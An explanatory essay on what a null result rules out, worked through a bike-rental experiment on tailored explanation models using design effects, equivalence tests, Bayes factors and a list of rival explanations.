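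## Working out what a null result rules out

The insight scores in the bike-rental experiment had room to rise, but the tailored group averaged 1.82 points out of 6 and the control group 1.88 (p = 0.659). We can estimate how large a benefit the experiment could have missed from the published averages and standard deviations, though not from the p-value alone, if we make an assumption about how alike one person's insights are.

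### Absence of evidence

A p-value above 0.05 means that chance alone could easily produce a difference like the observed one, but in a small experiment, so could a large true effect.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. If the difference they cared about was real, they had a 5% chance of a significant result, no better than the chance of a false positive if there was no difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

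A series of null results can hide a real effect for years. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a significant effect. Someone counting results would have rejected the drugs by 19 to 5, but the pooled data showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

### Power calculated from the result

Researchers often respond to a null result by calculating the experiment's power, using the observed effect as if it were the true effect. For the bike-rental experiment, the published test statistic of 0.44 gives a power of about 7%. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that the p-value completely determines this figure, so it adds no information beyond the p-value. A p-value of 0.659 gives a power of roughly 7% whether the study had 50 people or 50,000, and a p-value of 0.05 always gives about 50%.

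Replication Index, a website about the credibility of research, calls this one of the "less convincing arguments" against such calculations, because many useful statistics are transformations of one another. That is fair, since a transformation can make a number easier to understand. But Hoenig and Heisey have a stronger objection, which also applies when researchers calculate power for an effect they consider important instead of the one they observed.

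Suppose two experiments both find an advantage of 0.3 points for tailoring. The first is more precise, with a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.30 for the second.

| | Precise experiment | Imprecise experiment |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Power to detect a true benefit of 0.5 points | 88% | 38% |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.01 to 0.61 | −0.29 to 0.89 |

Neither result is significant, but the precise experiment is much closer to showing that tailoring works, because its confidence interval barely includes zero. Someone who reasons that a powerful experiment would have found a real effect will mistake it for the better evidence that tailoring does nothing. Power is useful for planning an experiment, but once the data are in, the confidence interval is the better guide to which effects remain plausible.

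### Five insights from one person

Before we can calculate an interval for the bike-rental experiment, we have to correct its statistical test. Rosenberger and colleagues treated about 533 scores as independent, although they came from 108 people who wrote about five insights each.

Treating repeated observations of the same person as independent is a common mistake. Altman and Bland (1997), in *Units of analysis*, mention an arthritis trial with a p-value of 0.00000001 from 3,944 observations of 58 patients. They also cite a review of 196 reports of drug trials, 63% of which used the wrong unit of analysis.

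How much the mistake matters depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. At 0, knowing how well someone did on one insight says nothing about that person's other insights. At 1, everybody gets the same score five times, and the last four insights add no information. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

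design effect = 1 + (number of insights per person − 1) × correlation

corrected standard error = uncorrected standard error × √(design effect)

Rosenberger and colleagues do not report the correlation. With an assumed value of 0.3, the calculation is as follows:

1. If the missing scores are spread evenly, the control group has about 271 scores and the tailored group about 262. The uncorrected standard error of the difference is √(1.20² ÷ 271 + 1.24² ÷ 262) = 0.106 points.
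2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.
3. The corrected standard error is 0.106 × √2.2 = 0.157 points.
4. The 95% interval for tailored minus control is −0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.157, or −0.37 to +0.25 points.

The difference of −0.06 was calculated from rounded averages. The published test statistic implies a value nearer −0.05, which would move the interval by only about 0.01. The next table shows the same calculation for other correlations, along with the 90% intervals needed for an equivalence test.

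| Assumed correlation | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the published test) | 0.11 | −0.27 to +0.15 | −0.23 to +0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −0.31 to +0.19 | −0.27 to +0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | −0.37 to +0.25 | −0.32 to +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | −0.42 to +0.30 | −0.36 to +0.24 |

A correlation of around 0.3 seems reasonable, but it is a guess. Careful writers tend to do well on all five insights, which raises the correlation, but some people write down one good idea and fill the rest of the list with trivial ones, which lowers it. Anyone with the raw scores could easily avoid the guess by averaging each person's scores and comparing the 55 averages in one group with the 53 in the other.

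Alternatively, a mixed-effects model keeps the individual scores. It gives each participant their own baseline, so a generally good writer doesn't count as five separate successes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a user study of another kind of readable model, used mixed-effects models for repeated answers, with baselines for items as well as participants.

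Recruiting more people increases precision more than asking each person for more insights. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes the same pattern in classes and hospital departments, where adding members to each group brings diminishing returns. With a correlation of 0.3, asking for ten insights instead of five would lower the standard error only from 0.157 to 0.144 points, while doubling the number of people would lower it to 0.111.

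### An equivalence test

Dependent observations are known mainly for producing false discoveries, but they also make the evidence for "no difference" in a null result look more precise than it is. An equivalence test shows how much this can matter.

The researcher sets a limit on either side of zero and runs two one-sided tests, one to exclude a benefit at least as large as the limit and one to exclude a harm at least as large. Both must be significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. (It is the 90% interval because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.)

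#### Choosing the limits

A limit should be the smallest effect of interest, which depends on what the effect is worth to somebody. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, imagine a school district considering a reading app. The district decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. In a trial with 100 pupils per group, the app raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations. In another with 10,000 per group, it raises them by 0.03. Both results have a p-value of 0.034, but the large trial shows that the app isn't worth buying, while the small one leaves the question open.

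For the bike-rental rubric, limits are easiest to interpret in points. A gain of 0.25 points per insight means people earn one extra point on one insight in four, for example by naming the exact hours of a peak instead of writing "in the morning". A gain of 0.5 means one extra point on every other insight. A company would probably care about 0.5, and might care about 0.25 if tailoring were cheap.

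Campbell (2022), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, also recommends the original units when people understand them. Standard deviations are useful for unfamiliar scales, but researchers can't just set the limit at, for example, half the standard deviation they observed, because the limit would then depend on the same data as the test. Campbell describes a valid version that accounts for the uncertainty in the standard deviation.

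*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) shows why the test is worth running on each outcome. It set limits of 0.20 points on scales from 1 to 5. Readers' credibility ratings for AI-assisted and AI-generated articles differed by 0.005 points, and the test ruled out a difference larger than 0.20. Their interest in reading such news in future differed by 0.154 points, also a null result, but the test could not rule out a difference larger than 0.20.

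Limits are easier to defend if researchers choose them before seeing the data. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether the value people put on safeguards, such as a right of appeal, changes when a hiring system makes more mistakes. Four of the five safeguards met the preregistered limits of ±0.05. The study also reports results for limits of ±0.03, so readers who disagree with the original limits can see how much depends on them. At ±0.03, the right of appeal and the opt-out still pass, but explanations and bias audits narrowly miss.

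Nobody set limits for the bike-rental experiment in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models as graders, also had no preset limits and calls its results "exclusion bounds". An exclusion bound shows how large an effect the data rule out, but does not imply that smaller effects are negligible. The results below are best read in the same way.

#### What the bike-rental data exclude

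The table gives the p-values of the equivalence tests and, in the last column, of the one-sided test for a benefit alone. A value below 0.05 means the data exclude the effects in question.

| Assumed correlation | Differences of 0.5 or more, either way | Differences of 0.25 or more, either way | Benefits of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the published test) | < 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | < 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.007 |
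| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

The data exclude average differences of half a point, even if the correlation is 1 (90% interval: −0.45 to +0.33). They exclude every difference of a quarter of a point only if we wrongly treat the insights as independent. A researcher who added an equivalence test to the published analysis would therefore have declared the groups equivalent within 0.25 points, although the experiment didn't contain enough information to show this.

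With a correlation of 0.3, no result could have fit within limits of ±0.25, because the 90% interval is 0.52 points wide and the limits are 0.50 apart. The experiment would have needed about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of the interval fitting within those limits when the true difference is zero.

Which side of the test matters depends on the decision. A designer deciding whether to build a tailored system only needs to know whether it would help enough, because they would not build it if it did nothing or did slight harm. The last column is enough for that decision, and there the data exclude a benefit of 0.25 points or more for any correlation up to about 0.5. Someone who already runs a tailored system and wants to know whether it harms users needs the other side of the test, where the evidence is weaker.

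Excluding a benefit of 0.25 points still leaves room for plausible smaller benefits. With a correlation of 0.3, people's average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.81 points, so 0.25 points is about 0.31 standard deviations. In the largest meta-analysis, adding any explanation to a prediction improved decisions by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on this scale. In the earlier example with forms A and B, perfect matching gained 0.16 points. Both benefits are well within the range the data allow.

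### The effect that the experiment could detect

The smallest true effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times its standard error. For the bike-rental experiment, this is 2.8 × 0.157 = 0.44 points, or 0.54 standard deviations between people. The figure in standard deviations depends only on the group sizes, 55 and 53, so it needs no assumption about the correlation.

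The next team can infer from this that an experiment of the same size is suited only to medium or large effects, but it doesn't give them an upper limit on the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey illustrate the difference with a sample whose average is 2 and whose 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. A true value of 4 lies inside the interval, so the data do not refute it. But the power to detect a value of 4 is 97%, so someone who relied on power would rule it out.

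In the bike-rental experiment, the two calculations differ in the opposite direction. A true benefit of 0.25 points had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result, yet the data exclude it because the tailored group happened to score slightly lower than the control group. If the true benefit were 0.25 points, a result that low or lower would occur only about 2% of the time.

### A Bayes factor for no difference

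Equivalence tests exclude large effects but do not measure how strongly the data support an effect of exactly zero. A Bayes factor compares the probability of the data under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no difference means the data are five times as probable under no difference as under the alternative.

The alternative has to state which effects are plausible, and how plausible each one is. Researchers do this with a prior distribution, which they should choose before seeing the data. Suppose that it is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. This gives a true difference of less than 0.4 points, in either direction, a probability of about two thirds, and makes differences above 0.8 points unlikely. Where s is this standard deviation, SE is the standard error and z is the observed difference divided by SE:

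Bayes factor = √(1 + s² ÷ SE²) × e^(−½ × z² × s² ÷ (s² + SE²))

With s = 0.4, SE = 0.157 and z = −0.38, this is 2.74 × 0.94, or about 2.6 to 1 in favour of no difference. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the experiment should now put the probability of no difference at 72%. Someone who thought an effect three times as likely as no effect should put that probability at 46%, so neither person can be confident about the answer.

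The Bayes factor also depends on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.2 points, the Bayes factor falls to 1.5, because an alternative hypothesis of mostly small effects predicts almost the same data as no effect. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the Bayes factor rises to 6.0, because the alternative gives much of its probability to large effects that did not occur. A researcher could therefore make the evidence against tailoring look stronger by choosing a prior that gives too much probability to large effects.

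The priors above give harm and benefit equal weight. Patra and Jha point out that a directional question needs a directional prior. If the alternative hypothesis is that tailoring can only help, with the same spread of 0.4 points, the Bayes factor is about 3.6. A conventional threshold for "substantial" evidence is 3, so the same data pass it with the directional prior but not with the symmetric one. Reporting both Bayes factors is better than arguing about whether the evidence is "substantial".

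This kind of Bayes factor measures the evidence for an effect of exactly zero, while an equivalence test checks whether an effect is too small to matter. In the reading-app trial with 10,000 pupils per group, the Bayes factor modestly favours a gain of exactly zero, even though the p-value is 0.034. The equivalence test shows that any gain is too small to be worth paying for, which matters more to a designer. Choosing a different model for each user is also unlikely to have an average effect of exactly zero, so the equivalence test seems more useful here.

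### How often null results are inconclusive

The bike-rental result is more informative than many null results. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a project that repeated laboratory experiments in cancer biology. The project treated 15 of the original effects as null results, and counted a repetition as successful if neither it nor the original experiment found a significant effect. By that standard, 11 of the 15 succeeded.

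This rule rewards bad experiments, because a team can almost guarantee a "successful" repetition by using very few samples. In one of the pairs, both experiments estimated large effects, but the samples were so small that neither estimate was significant. The project therefore counted the pair as a successfully repeated null result.

Pawel and colleagues applied stricter tests to the same 15 pairs:

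| Requirement for both experiments in a pair | Pairs that met it |
|---|---|
| No significant effect | 11 of 15 |
| Equivalence test with limits of 0.74 standard deviations | 4 of 15 |
| Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect | 1 of 15 |

Limits of 0.74 standard deviations are wide, since common limits in clinical research correspond to only about 0.12 to 0.14. To reach 11 successes again with an equivalence test, Pawel and colleagues would have had to treat effects of more than two standard deviations as negligible.

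Three of the pairs had the opposite problem. They came from one original paper with 514 observations and a repetition with 1,153. These samples were large enough to show that the effects were probably not zero, but they were still within the equivalence limits. The Bayes factor and the equivalence test therefore gave conflicting results, as they should when an effect is real but small.

The bike-rental data would pass the equivalence test with limits of 0.74 standard deviations (about 0.60 points), but would miss the Bayes factor threshold with the symmetric prior.

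A null result can be strong evidence of no effect. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average, though it varied a great deal. Larger samples generally gave stronger evidence, but most experiments on explanations have samples closer in size to those of laboratory studies than to those of large clinical trials.

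### From the statistical conclusion to the substantive one

The intervals above describe the average difference between two groups, with one algorithm, one set of models and one rubric, so even a very narrow interval around zero would not settle the broader question of whether tailoring can improve insight.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the algorithm finds a suitable model for 70% of people and the control group's random draw does so for 50%. The difference between the group averages is then only a fifth of the benefit of a suitable model. Ruling out a difference of 0.25 points between the groups therefore rules out only a benefit of 1.25 points or more per insight for the people who gain a suitable model. The average insight earns less than two points, so a benefit that size would be very large. The experiment has therefore ruled out very little about the value of a suitable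 model.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes the usual approach, which is to list the plausible rival explanations and look for evidence that rules them out. It quotes the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who wrote in 1959 that if important alternatives fit the evidence, "the question is unsettled, even if the evidence is experimental". At least six explanations fit the bike-rental result.

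| Explanation | What we should see if it is true | A test that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring has no benefit, because the same form suits everyone | People do as well with another user's form as with their own, even when the forms differ greatly | Compare own and swapped forms, using a sensitive measure and an equivalence test with limits set in advance |
| The models were too alike | Changing the model hardly affects anyone's score, but a very different form does | Give people the simplest and the fullest model on different datasets, then add a form such as plain text |
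| Ratings were the wrong signal | The model a person rates highest is often not the one that person understands best | Choose models by ratings for one group and by test answers for another |
| The insight score was insensitive | A lesson about the model improves answers on a comprehension test but hardly changes the insight score | Add a group that gets the lesson, and use both measures |
| The participants were too able | Tailoring helps people who read graphs poorly and makes little difference to the rest | Measure graph skills first, recruit people with a wide range of them, and test the interaction |
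| Many controls got a suitable model by chance | Tailored users do better than people with deliberately unsuitable models | Add a group whose models come from users with opposite ratings |

Several of these may be true at once. For example, experienced managers might have coped with any of the models, while the rubric gave them little credit for what they understood. It therefore makes sense to start with the lesson, the positive control described earlier, so that the team can replace an insensitive measure before running the other tests.

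The next step is to compare the simplest and the fullest models. If the choice of model makes no difference to anybody, better signals and a stronger control group can't help, because an algorithm gains nothing by choosing among forms that all work equally well. Researchers must make this comparison within each person, or between groups of users they defined in advance, because equal averages can hide opposite effects.

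The first explanation in the table, that personalisation has no benefit, is the hardest to establish because flaws in an experiment can also produce a null result. It is convincing only when the forms of explanation clearly differ, the measure responds to a lesson, the participants have different skills, and the interval excludes any benefit large enough to matter.

### Reporting a null result

A useful report of a null result gives the difference in the original units, its interval, the effects that the data exclude and the comparison they apply to. "Personalisation did not significantly affect insight quality" is accurate but omits most of this. Researchers should also explain their choice of the smallest effect of interest and, if they set it after the study, say so and show the results for several values.

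For the bike-rental experiment, such a report could read: "Participants with tailored models scored 0.06 points lower out of 6 than participants with randomly chosen models (95% confidence interval −0.37 to 0.25, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between insights from the same person). The data rule out an average benefit of 0.25 points or more for this algorithm, rubric and control group, but not a smaller benefit or a modest harm."
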